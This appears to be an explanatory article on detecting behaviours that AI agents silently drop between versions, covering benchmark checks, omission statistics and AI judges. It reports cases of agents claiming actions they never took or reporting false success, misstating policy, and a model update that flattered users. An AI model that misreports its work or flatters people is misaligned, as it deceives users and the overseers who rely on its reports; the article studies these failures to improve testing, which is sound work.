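# Detecting behaviour that an AI agent has silently stopped showing

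## What it means for an agent to stop doing something

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, for example to look up a record, send an email or move money. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that runs each tool call and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out that anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the harness together, so it makes sense to treat the model, its prompt (the standing instructions) and the harness as one thing.

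A version is one particular combination of these parts. Switching to a cheaper model, shortening the prompt or renaming a tool creates a new version. Sometimes the model changes without the developers knowing, because another company hosts it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which includes a small manual trial of Anthropic's Claude models, reports a database function that passed every test with the model Sonnet 4 and failed a test for safe encoding the next day. The paper suggests that a silent change in the provider's infrastructure was the cause. That may be right, but a language model's output also varies from run to run, and one failure is not enough to show which explanation is correct.

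Each run of an agent can leave a trace, which OpenAI's *Trace grading* defines as the end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. In practice the most useful parts are the messages, the tool calls with their arguments, and the results, all in order. The outcome is separate from the trace. In Anthropic's example, an agent may tell a customer that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A behaviour is anything recognisable that an agent does in a run, such as a tool call, a question to the user or a warning in the final answer.

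### Omission and commission

The vocabulary for missing steps comes from the study of human error. In 1980 Swain and Guttmann drafted a handbook on human reliability in nuclear power plants for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They call it an error of omission when an operator fails to perform a task or one of its steps, and an error of commission when the operator performs it incorrectly, does something unnecessary, or performs steps out of order or at the wrong time. In one of their examples, which fits agents rather well, a phone call interrupts a maintenance technician, who then resumes the procedure at the wrong place and skips a step.

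Swain and Guttmann also insist on distinguishing an error from its consequences. If an operator spills coffee on the floor instead of the control panel, only luck prevents damage. They call this a "no-cost error" and want plant managers to act on it before a damaging one follows. Omissions in software are often no-cost errors.

A silent omission is the absence of a behaviour that the task required, with no error, crash or visible gap in the answer. An agent that crashes halfway through a task also omits steps, but everyone can see the crash. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example from banking in which two agents file the same dispute over an unauthorised transaction. The bank wants the customer to confirm the report in writing, and US rules require it to tell the customer this and supply an address. One agent passes on this information and the other does not, but their dispute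 records are identical.

Yu and colleagues then ran seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields. Of the 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right final state, but only 13.8% also met the requirements for how the agent got there. So 80.1% of the runs that looked successful had failed at least one process requirement. Not all of these failures were omissions, since a misleading promise to a customer also counted as a failure. The 80.1% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these runs with a silent omission.

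*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures how much harm omissions do in medical advice. The researchers gave 31 language models 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked a specialist for advice. They listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in these cases, and at least three physicians rated each action on a scale from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or above counted as harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or below counted as harm of commission. For a simple urinary infection, failing to recommend a urine test would be a harm of omission, and recommending opioids would be a harm of commission.

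The worst model gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 22.2% of cases. Across all the models, omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors. Part of that share comes from the design of the test, because omissions made up 63.9% of severe errors even for a reference model that chose its actions at random. A mid-2026 revision of the study reports potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, with omissions making up more than 80% of severe errors. Doing nothing scored 37%, worse than every model.

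Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader was strict and often recorded an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. Even allowing for that, the direction of the result is hard to dispute. They consider it dangerous because "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive". *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) found a similar imbalance on clinical questions chosen to set caution against helpfulness. Claude Opus, which graded its own answers, averaged 0.16 on a three-point scale of harm by commission and 0.79 on a four-point scale of harm by omission.

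### Lost behaviour and behaviour that never existed

Neither medical study can show whether an earlier model would have included the missing advice. The answer affects what a tester can do about the omission.

If an agent has never given the notice about written confirmation, nothing in its history shows the gap, so somebody has to know the regulation to find it. Yu and colleagues had to extract 55 obligations from legal materials before they could grade any runs. If the agent used to give the notice and then stopped, a tester can find the omission by comparing new runs with old ones, even if nobody ever wrote down that the notice was compulsory. The earlier runs form a baseline, provided somebody kept them and judged that version of the agent acceptable.

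An invented example will serve from here on. An online shop has an agent that handles refund requests. In each run it takes five steps:

1. It verifies the customer's identity.
2. It fetches the order.
3. It reads the shop's refund policy.
4. It issues the refund, or declines it.
5. It writes a note for the shop's records.

The shop moves to a new version with a newer model. The new version verifies identity, fetches the order, issues the refund and writes the note, but it no longer reads the policy. Most refunds are still correct, because the shop's main rule is a 30-day limit, which is common enough for the model to apply unprompted. The policy also has exceptions, such as a 14-day limit on opened electronics. Suppose 40 of 1,000 requests in a month fall under an exception. The new version skips the policy lookup in all 1,000 runs, but this can make at most 40 refunds wrong. The other 960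 omissions are no-cost errors in Swain and Guttmann's sense. Somebody who checks only the refunds sees a success rate of at least 96%, even though the policy lookup has gone from appearing in every trace to appearing in none.

*trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of AI models that grade agents, calls this fault "skipped precondition" and illustrates it with an agent that issues a refund without confirming eligibility. Anthropic's guide includes an illustrative test for a refund agent that requires calls to verify identity, process the refund and send a confirmation, but not a call to fetch the policy. A separate line asks an AI judge whether the answer was based on the policy, so detecting a skipped policy fetch would depend on that judge.

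Engineers call a loss between versions a regression. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which concerns models that judge how well search results match a query, defines it as a strict loss of prior capability. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six model updates on six benchmarks and found that an update can raise average accuracy while the new model fails individual questions that the old one got right. No single signal predicted which questions these would be. Both papers deal with answers that a grader can mark right or wrong. The refund agent is a harder case because its answers are mostly still right. Agents in wide use also regress, as users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found between February and April 2026.

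### Opportunities

Reading the policy is easy to count because every refund request calls for it. Many other behaviours are needed less often. Suppose the old refund agent also asked, when an order was a gift, whether the money should go to the giver or the recipient. If gifts make up 5% of requests and the new version stops asking, 95% of its runs look exactly as they did before.

The remedy is to divide by the number of opportunities, which are the runs, or points in a run, at which the task calls for a given behaviour. Among 1,000 requests there are 50 gift orders. The old version asked its question in 48 of them, and the new version asked it in none. That is a fall from 96% to zero over opportunities, but over all runs it is a fall from 4.8% to zero, which looks like a small fluctuation.

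The NRC handbook measures human error in the same way, dividing the number of times people made a particular error by the number of times they could have made it. Hospitals do something similar with hand washing. In the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Alcohol-based handrub*, the denominator is the number of moments at which a health worker should clean their hands. Unnecessary washing, which does nothing to stop infection, does not count.

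That last rule matters for agents too. A new version might ask 48 customers who bought something for themselves the gift question and ask none of the 50 who bought gifts, and the total would not change. Anthropic faced a related problem with web search, where testing only queries that should trigger a search can produce a model that searches for almost everything. Its engineers therefore wrote some test cases that needed a search and some that did not.

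Raw frequencies also change when customers' requests change. In January, when people return Christmas presents, gift orders might rise to 15% of requests, and the question would appear three times as often in the traces of an unchanged agent. By March it might be rare again. Dividing by the number of opportunities removes this effect.

The drawback is that somebody has to decide what counts as an opportunity. Yu and colleagues attach conditions to each rule that state when it applies. For instance, the bank's notice about written confirmation is due only if the bank requires that confirmation. For the gift question, the trace must show that the order was a gift. If the order record has no field for this, a tester cannot tell whether the agent forgot the question or had no need to ask it.

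### What it proves to see nothing

A tester runs the new refund agent a number of times and never sees it read the policy. These runs put an upper limit on how common the behaviour can still be, but they don't prove that it has gone. The limit is easy to calculate.

Let p be the true rate at which the new version reads the policy when it should. The chance that it fails to do so at one opportunity is 1 − p. The chance that it fails at n opportunities in a row, if they are independent of each other, is (1 − p)^n. A high rate makes a long run of failures unlikely, so the question is how high p can be before the observation becomes implausible. The usual convention draws the line at a chance of 5%:

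(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons who report operations without complications. The paper applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the series.

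They give the approximation for n above 30. Below that the exact formula is safer:

| Opportunities, behaviour never seen | Rule of three | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | no use | 63% |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |

If 60 refund runs contain no policy lookup, the new version may still look up the policy in up to about 5% of runs. For most purposes, that is rare enough to treat the behaviour as stopped.

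The gift question shows what happens when a tester puts the wrong n into the formula. If the agent never asks it in 60 ordinary runs, setting n to 60 gives the same upper limit of 5% of runs, but a healthy agent would ask it about that often. The tester should set n to the number of gift orders, and 60 ordinary runs will contain only about three. Three missed opportunities are compatible with an agent that still asks the question on up to 63% of gift orders. To collect 60 gift orders, the tester needs about 1,200 ordinary runs or must pick gift orders on purpose.

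The runs may also not be independent. Anthropic warns that trials fail together when they share a limitation of the test environment, such as too little memory. If the policy server was down on the afternoon of the test, all 60 runs lack the lookup for the same reason and provide about as much information as one run.

The more complete the record, the more an absence from it shows. *Missing data as data*, an article on what gaps in large datasets can show, compares a city where 99% of the people report no burglaries with one where only 10% have reported at all. Nobody can rule out a burglary in either city, but in the first it must at least be rare. A shop that stores every trace has a complete record, so it knows whether its agent read the policy last month and needs the rule of three only to draw conclusions about next month.

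The same arithmetic applies to the baseline. If the old version read the policy in all 60 of its recorded runs, it may still have skipped reading it up to 5% of the time, so a single new run that skips it may not mean the agent's behaviour has changed.

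## Why tests written in advance still pass

Before the shop in the refund example switches to a new version of its agent, its engineers run that version on a fixed set of requests and apply checks to each run. A check is one condition, written in advance, that a run either meets or fails, such as "the order record shows a refund of $40". The version that never reads the refund policy can pass all of these checks, even if the engineers wrote them carefully.

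### What a check has to depend on

Suppose the engineers could run the agent twice on the same request, once with the policy lookup and once without it, and change nothing else about the agent. Let r₁ be the run with the lookup, r₀ the run without it, and c a check that returns pass or fail. The check can reveal the loss of the lookup only if

c(r₁) ≠ c(r₀)

If a check passes both with and without the lookup, it gives no information about whether the lookup happened, and repeating the check doesn't help. A set of tests can reveal the loss only if at least one combination of request and check gives a different result without the lookup, and somebody notices the change.

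The same check can depend on a behaviour for one request and not for another. If a customer returns opened headphones after 20 days, the 14-day limit has passed, but an agent that hasn't read the policy will probably pay the refund anyway, so a check on the refund depends on the agent reading the policy. If the customer returns a jumper after 20 days, the refund is due, and the check passes whether or not the agent read the policy.

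Apart from such lucky cases, a check can detect the loss of a behaviour only if its author had that behaviour in mind. Even a behaviour that somebody did think of can disappear unnoticed, as some of the following cases show.

### The end state comes out the same

Many tests of agents check only the outcome of a run. The best-known example is τ-bench, a standard set of test tasks from the company Sierra in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks from τ-bench's second version, describes the scoring rule. The database must end in exactly the state that the task's listed correct actions would produce, and the agent must have told the customer every fact on a list. An AI judge also grades whether the agent followed the airline's policy, but this grade does not count towards the score.

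Looking up the policy changes no record, so a test that grades only the final records penalises the refund agent for skipping the lookup only when a request falls under one of the policy's exceptions. About 4% of requests do. If the engineers draw 50 test requests at random, they can expect two such requests, but there is a 13% chance (0.96^50) that they draw none. In that case, checking the refunds cannot show whether the agent skipped the lookup.

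*SABER* (2025) gives an idea of how much such scores depend on state-changing steps, such as cancelling a booking. In τ-bench traces, it separated these from steps that only gather information. With each additional deviation in the number of state-changing steps, the odds of success fell by 55% to 92% on airline tasks and by 87% to 96% on retail tasks, depending on the model. The paper concludes that these deviations are the decisive predictors of failure, but this is partly a result of the scoring. If success mostly means a correct database, a skipped lookup can lower the score only by causing a wrong entry or a missing fact.

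### Doing nothing satisfies a prohibition

Suppose the shop's engineers worry about improper refunds. They write ten test refund requests that arrive after the deadline, and check that the agent issues no refund. An agent that reads the policy and declines the requests will pass, but so will an agent that never replies.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten widely used agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* and found that τ-bench can pass an agent that does nothing. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. An agent passes these tasks if it leaves the database unchanged. They make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, so an agent that returns only empty responses gets those scores. An agent built on GPT-4o,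 an OpenAI model from 2024, had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

Many stronger models also scored less than the idle agent. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 model configurations on 50 airline tasks with the same general-purpose harness. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 54%, but GPT-5 at medium effort reached 30% and o3 20%. The idle agent's 38% is 19 tasks and GPT-5's 30% is 15, so GPT-5 must have failed at least four tasks that the idle agent passes. Failing such a task can be a real error, such as changing a ticket that should stay as it is. But these 19 tasks can't reveal omissions, because an agent could stop looking up bookings, then stop explaining its refusals and finally stop answering at all, and still get full marks on them.

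Later versions have fixed this only in places. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) kept the original's database and communication checks. For their new telecom tasks, they also verified that each task stays unsolved until every step of the solution has taken place, so an idle agent can't pass. The *tau2 bench* documentation page for EvalScope, a testing tool, reproduces the record of one cancellation task from this version. The task has no required actions or facts, and its only other criterion is a sentence stating that the agent should refuse. If the score ignores that sentence, an agent that says and does nothing gets a perfect score.

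In one edition, Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, which runs on the UK government's testing framework, an airline run succeeds only if the agent makes all required tool calls correctly and a grading model finds that it met the goals written in plain language. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard now also offers *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a subset of 26 tasks. Its stated reasons for excluding the others include wrong answer keys, vague descriptions and dates in the past, but not that an agent could pass by doing nothing. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the third version, corrects many airline, retail and telecom tasks and adds a banking domain, which it also scores by updates to the database. In November 2026, *AppSci-Bench* was still using the second version's rule unchanged. The rule that rewarded an idle agent is therefore still in use, although such an agent might no longer score exactly 38%, since many tasks have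 changed.

### An average absorbs the loss

A check can also work perfectly and still go unnoticed. Suppose the engineers did think of gift orders and wrote a check that the agent asks who should receive the money. They run 1,000 requests, of which 50 concern gifts, and the new version also happens to write better notes for the shop's records. To keep the sums simple, no run fails both checks:

| Result | Old version | New version |
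|---|---|---|
| Failed: gift question not asked | 2 | 50 |
| Failed: faulty note | 60 | 10 |
| Passed everything | 938 | 940 |

The new version of the agent no longer asks the gift question, and the check written for it failed on all 50 gift orders. The success rate still rises from 93.8% to 94.0%, so an engineer who looks only at that number will approve the new version.

When there are few test cases, random variation may hide the loss even without an improvement elsewhere. Inspect Evals reports that GPT-5 succeeded on 58% of the airline tasks, with a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. The error is that large because there are only 50 tasks and the agent attempted each one once. A drop of five points would be smaller than the standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

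### No test request calls for the behaviour

Even an ideal check for the gift question detects nothing if none of the test requests concerns a gift. If 5% of requests concern gifts, a random sample of 40 would include none about 13% of the time (0.95^40). But engineers often write test requests themselves, which makes this estimate unreliable. An engineer who didn't think of gifts when writing the checks probably didn't think of them when writing the requests either.

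A written policy can have such gaps too. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, read the airline policy of τ²-bench clause by clause and found 15 places where it is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. For example, the policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but allows the customer to upgrade the cabin, and doesn't state whether an upgraded ticket can then be changed. Test runs confirmed that five of the 15 gaps affected results, on seven of the 50 tasks. Cao found the other ten only by reading the policy. If no task tests such a gap, an agent could switch from refusing a request to granting it without affecting its score.

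### Violations behind passing scores

How often does a good score hide a bad run? Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to measure this with a method they call Procedure-Aware Evaluation. They gave τ-bench's airline and retail tasks to three models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, and ran each task four times. Another model played the customer. An AI judge then read the whole transcript, the policy and the expected solution, and graded the run on six conditions:

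- The agent's actions complied with the policy.
- Its statements about the policy were true.
- Its claims about what it had done matched its tool calls.
- The data it reported matched the data it had retrieved.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

Each condition scores 1 or 0, and the method multiplies all six by the benchmark's own score, so a single violation turns a success into a failure. Cao and colleagues call such a run a "corrupt success".

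| Model and domain | Reported success | Success with no violation | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Between 27% and 78% of reported successes contained at least one violation. On the retail tasks, Mistral beats Kimi on reported success but falls behind it once violations are counted.

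Most of these violations were not skipped steps. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 corrupt successes on the airline tasks by hand and found 178 errors, since one run can contain several. In 95 of these, the agent misstated the policy or the data, for example by inventing a departure time. In another 22, the agent's claims did not match its actions. Most of the published examples of this type show a customer agreeing to an action that the agent then never carried out, although in at least four of the 22 the simulated customer had ended the conversation too early. A further 50 errors broke policy, a category that combines forbidden actions with missing checks, and most of the published examples are forbidden actions. The remaining 11 concerned the customer's wishes and unanswered questions. Skipped steps therefore made up between roughly a tenth and just under half of the errors.

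One of the published runs shows an omission like the one at the refund shop. A customer asks Kimi to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to New York's LaGuardia airport. The agent opens three of the customer's five reservations, mistakes a trip from Newark to Orlando for the right one, and hands the customer over to a human colleague with a summary of the wrong booking. It never opens the reservation the customer asked about. The correct outcome was to leave that reservation uncancelled, so the database matched the expected result and the run received full marks.

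These figures depend on the reliability of an AI judge, GPT-5, which was also one of the three models under test. When people reviewed 150 of its assessments, they agreed with 89.3%, and the review of the 131 airline cases upheld about 94% to 95%. The airline review covers only runs in which the judge had reported a violation, so it doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. Some violations may also be debatable, because the airline policy has the gaps that Cao later catalogued. The range of 27% to 78% is a rough measure for three models on one benchmark, and even its lower end means that about one in four recorded successes involved a violation.

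### Faults of omission in ordinary software

Software testers had this problem long before there were AI agents. A fault of omission is a bug that consists of missing code, such as a program that never handles a full disk. Marick (2000), in *Faults of Omission*, distinguished omissions in the code, in the design and in the requirements. If a requirement is missing, the programmer may implement the specification perfectly and the tester may confirm it, but the software will still lack something its users need.

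Estimates of how many bugs are omissions vary. The blogger Cook quotes the software engineer Robert Glass, who attributed roughly 35% of defects to missing logic paths and another 40% to unusual combinations of paths. Cook adds the two and concludes that three out of four bugs are omissions. That seems too high, since in the second group every path may exist and only the combination went untested. Marick, who had once surveyed classifications of errors, commented on Cook's post that 75% was on the high side and that the share depends heavily on context.

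Developers often judge their tests by code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs at least once during testing. *Coverage and Its Discontents*, by Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, explains that people want to know whether their tests will detect enough bugs, but they measure coverage instead because bug detection is usually impractical to measure directly. Coverage is a poor substitute when the bug is an omission. Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) gives the example of a program that calls a function that can return a fatal error, a recoverable error or a success. The program handles the fatal error and treats everything else as a success, so the code for recovering from an error is missing. One test with a fatal error and one with a success will run every line, and coverage reaches 100%. A third test, with a recoverable error, would expose the bug, but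 it might look redundant because it would add nothing to coverage.

Coverage is the fraction of code that the tests run, so code that nobody wrote is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Coverage is slightly more useful for agents. The refund agent still has its policy tool after it stops using it, so the engineers could count how many of its tools the test runs call. If each of its five steps has its own tool, that figure falls from five out of five to four out of five. But the gift question is just a sentence in a conversation and has no tool, so losing it doesn't change the figure.

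### What OpenAI's tests missed

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, describes how the update passed its tests. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who were given the update in a trial seemed to like it. A few of the expert testers who tried the model by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the evaluation and trial results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

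The case could be classed as both commission and omission, because the model flattered users and had also lost its willingness to disagree with them. No check in the release process tested for that willingness. If anything, the trial with users favoured the change, since people tend to enjoy agreement.

Nor had OpenAI failed to think of the problem. Its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. The concern existed in a document and in the minds of some testers, but nobody had turned it into a check that could stop a release. That may be more common than a behaviour that truly never occurred to anyone. (Anthropic's tests also showed no regression at first in the Claude Code case of 2026.)

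### The reply "write more checks"

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy to its release evaluations. Most engineers would also respond to an incident by writing a check that would have caught it. StickyMinds' *Testing What You Can't See* suggests a more systematic approach, in which a team collects all the bugs that escaped over the past six months, works out what symptoms each one would have produced, and then looks for gaps in its reviews, tests and tools. The exercise takes between a lunch hour and a day.

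Adding a check after an incident is worthwhile because behaviours that broke once may well break again, and incidents tend to involve behaviours that matter to somebody. The refund shop can add the check "the trace contains a policy lookup before any refund". That check satisfies the inequality on every refund, whether or not an exception applies, so the policy lookup can't silently disappear again.

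A silent omission may never cause an incident. When the refund agent ignores the 14-day limit, customers receive refunds that the policy doesn't allow, and they have little reason to complain. The shop might only find out from an audit of its accounts.

Adding one check after each incident is also a slow way to get better at catching new kinds of loss. If an agent has 200 recognisable behaviours, the checks cover 20 of them, and each new version loses one behaviour at random, the tests have a 10% chance of revealing the loss. After ten incidents and ten new checks, the chance is 15%. Real losses aren't random, and a sensible team covers the most dangerous behaviours first, so this example exaggerates the problem.

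Checks written for single cases can also contradict each other. Cao compared the second and third versions of τ-bench and found that the maintainers had changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had identified as affected by gaps in the policy. They changed the instructions to the simulated customer or the expected actions, but not the policy. One task now requires the agent to let a customer upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change the flight, while another requires it to refuse. Cao argues that one clarifying sentence in the policy would have resolved the question for these tasks and for future ones.

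A stricter check can also wrongly fail an agent that found a legitimate alternative. In one run that Cao and colleagues describe, GPT-5 rightly refused to cancel or change a customer's ticket, then offered a new booking, which the policy allows. The customer accepted, but the simulation ended before the agent could book. If it had booked, the run would have failed, because the expected solution allowed no change to the database. Similarly, if the refund shop later puts its whole policy into the agent's prompt, the check for a policy lookup will fail every run, even though the agent no longer needs to look the policy up.

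It helps to write checks before an incident and base them on what the agent is supposed to do instead of what it visibly does. Cook makes this point about ordinary programs. People who write tests after the code tend to treat the code as a list of things to test, so they miss whatever it leaves out. He recommends getting a fresh perspective, for instance by having one person write the code and another write the tests. In the refund example, a second engineer could write a check for each step of the shop's five-step procedure. This would catch the missing policy lookup before the new version reached customers.

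It would not catch the gift question if the old model had asked it unprompted, because then only the old version's traces contain it.

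## Why people and AI judges overlook missing steps

A check covers only what somebody wrote down, so the shop in the refund example might also ask an engineer to read some of the new version's traces. In each trace, the four remaining steps look correct and come in a sensible order, and nothing marks where the policy lookup used to be. An engineer who is only checking whether anything looks wrong probably won't notice that a step is missing, though one who knows the five-step procedure by heart may.

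### People learn from presence more easily than from absence

A related difficulty is the feature-positive effect, in which animals and people learn more easily from the presence of a distinguishing feature than from its absence. Jenkins and Sainsbury first described it in 1969, in pigeons. *Addition versus deletion as a signal* (Hearst and Wolff, 1989) explains the usual design. On every trial a pigeon sees a green key that it can peck, and on some trials the key also shows a small white square. Food follows only the trials with the square for one group of birds, and only the trials without it for another.

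In *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning*, Sainsbury (1969) found that pigeons learned to tell two displays apart when the distinctive feature, a square, was on the rewarded display. They failed to learn when it was on the unrewarded one, even though the square separated the two kinds of trial perfectly for both groups.

Newman, Wolff and Hearst found the feature-positive effect in people in 1980. *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (Rassin, 2023) describes their experiment. Participants saw cards with four symbols each, guessed whether each card was "good", and then learned whether they were right. For some participants the good cards had a triangle, and for others the good cards had no triangle. The first group needed 17.8 trials on average to discover the rule, and the second needed 62.9.

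One possible reason is that people only have to recognise a symbol that is on the card, but to name a missing one they have to recall what earlier cards showed. There is also no end to the things a card doesn't contain. Rassin stresses that nobody has tested these explanations. In the usual pigeon experiment, the key goes dark between trials and no food comes, so the square is also missing at times when there is never any food. This makes its absence a weaker predictor than its presence. Hearst and Wolff showed that this doesn't fully explain why pigeons have more trouble learning from an absence. They removed the pauses, so that the key stayed green and only the square came and went. In one version, all seven birds that had to respond to the square's appearance were pecking almost only at the right times by the fourth day, compared with one of the seven that had to respond to its disappearance.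 The second group kept improving over the 20 days of training, so pigeons can learn from an absence, but more slowly.

The size of the effect in people varies a lot. In Richardson and Massel's 1982 study, the same participants needed 39 trials for a rule based on presence and 59 for one based on absence. Rassin gave 82 students ten pages of symbols and asked them to work out what predicted a picture of a cat on each page. On average, they solved 2.93 of the five presence problems and 2.52 of the five absence problems. Only 40% did better on presence, and 20% on absence. Each page showed all ten of its examples at once, with no time limit, so these students had less to remember than people who saw one card after another. That may explain the smaller difference. If so, an engineer would notice missing steps more easily with an old trace and a new one side by side.

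All these experiments measure how people discover a rule, but a reviewer often knows the rule already. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients after researchers had planted errors in them. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Omissions may have been no harder to catch because physicians know what such a message should contain. They still missed most errors of both kinds, so expert readers aren't a dependable safeguard either.

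### AbsenceBench

Paying people to read thousands of traces is too expensive, so developers often use an AI judge, a language model that grades runs or answers. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find missing text under very easy conditions. The model received a document and a copy with 10% of its elements deleted, and had to list exactly what was missing. If the original was 117, 121, 125, 129 and the copy was 117, 125, 129, the right answer was 121.

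The test has 4,302 such tasks in three domains: lines of poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub. An original and its copy together average about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), which is short for a modern model.

Fu and colleagues scored the answers by F1, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of the missing elements that the model listed, and precision is the share of its list that was really missing. F1 is their harmonic mean:

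F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If ten lines are missing and a model lists eight lines, six of which are among the missing ones, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is about 67%. Recall alone is not enough, because a model could score 100% by copying out the whole original.

Of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average F1 of 71.2% when it could reason before answering. The best models scored about 95% on number sequences, but the highest score on code changes was 40.0%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. Reasoning improved scores only modestly, and the models often wrote several times as much text as the document contained, perhaps because they were trying to reconstruct it.

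To test whether the comparison itself was the hard part, Fu and colleagues asked three of the models to find sentences from *Harry Potter* inserted into poems and code changes. The models scored nearly 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. When lines had been deleted instead, the same models scored between 30% and 74% on poems and between 29% and 36% on code.

The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially in poems and number sequences. This is a problem for people who test agents, because they usually want to find one missing step among many that remain.

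Fu and colleagues hypothesise that models miss deleted text because of how attention works. Transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, use attention to determine which parts of a text are relevant to each other. Each part supplies a "key" that the others can match. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, has no key to match.

AbsenceBench tested the hypothesis that transformer attention has trouble with gaps by putting a marker such as "missing line" wherever text had been deleted. Across three models and two kinds of marker, F1 rose by an average of 35.7% relative to the score without markers. Llama 4 Maverick went from 40.2% to 62.1% with the better marker. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show how many gaps there are and where to look, which would help human readers too, even though they don't have transformer attention.

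All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In June 2026, the leaderboard on the site for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still had 71.2 as its top score and listed no newer models. Current models are much stronger in general and may well score higher, but the leaderboard can't show by how much. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program can solve the task in time proportional to the length of the documents. A model that can run code could write that program, so a high score today might only show that it had done so.

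### When the judge has no original to compare with

A judge that grades agents usually has a harder task than AbsenceBench. It sees the new trace but no earlier trace that contains the missing step. It also has to recognise the step by its meaning, since an agent can word the gift question in many ways.

The study by Fox and colleagues is closer to this situation. Their judges read the transcript of a medical consultation and had to find errors in a note about it. The researchers built pairs of notes, one correct and the other with exactly one error. In 293 pairs the flawed note left out a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained an added or altered fact. They tested eight judge designs, which varied in whether the prompt asked about completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it judged the note once or eight times.

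The judges never saw the two notes together, but the researchers compared the scores afterwards, counting ties as half. For added or altered facts, the flawed note got the worse score in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the design. For omissions the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance.

Telling the judge to look for omissions made it flag more notes without making it much more accurate. In the simplest design that asked for completeness, the judge flagged 40.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 31.8% of the correct ones. To keep costs down, the judges in this comparison answered without reasoning first. One prompt from the same study did clearly better when the researchers let the judge reason. Two designs showed the same imbalance with a judge from a second model family.

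A stronger model may report more omissions without being better at detecting them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) examined AI reviewers of answer keys, such as lists of acceptable synonyms. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. For a frontier model, the ratio was only 1.4 to 1.5. The study attributes the smaller gap to a greater willingness to add entries, not a better ability to find the missing ones. The smaller models already suggested about one unnecessary addition per complete list, and when two entries were missing, they found them only 10% to 15% of the time. A judge that reports more omissions will find more of them by chance, but someone then has to sort out the false alarms.

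### Agents that report success when they have failed

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied judges of agents directly, focusing on false success, where an agent claims to have completed a task but the database shows that it hasn't. Advani's false successes are all in runs that the benchmark marked as failed, whereas Cao and colleagues counted violations in runs that the benchmark marked as passed.

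Advani collected 9,876 public τ²-bench runs from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of these, 1,730 had failed. Search patterns sorted the failures by the agent's last message. A message such as "your refund has been processed" counted as false success, and one such as "I'm unable to approve this" counted as honest failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. A human reviewer checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

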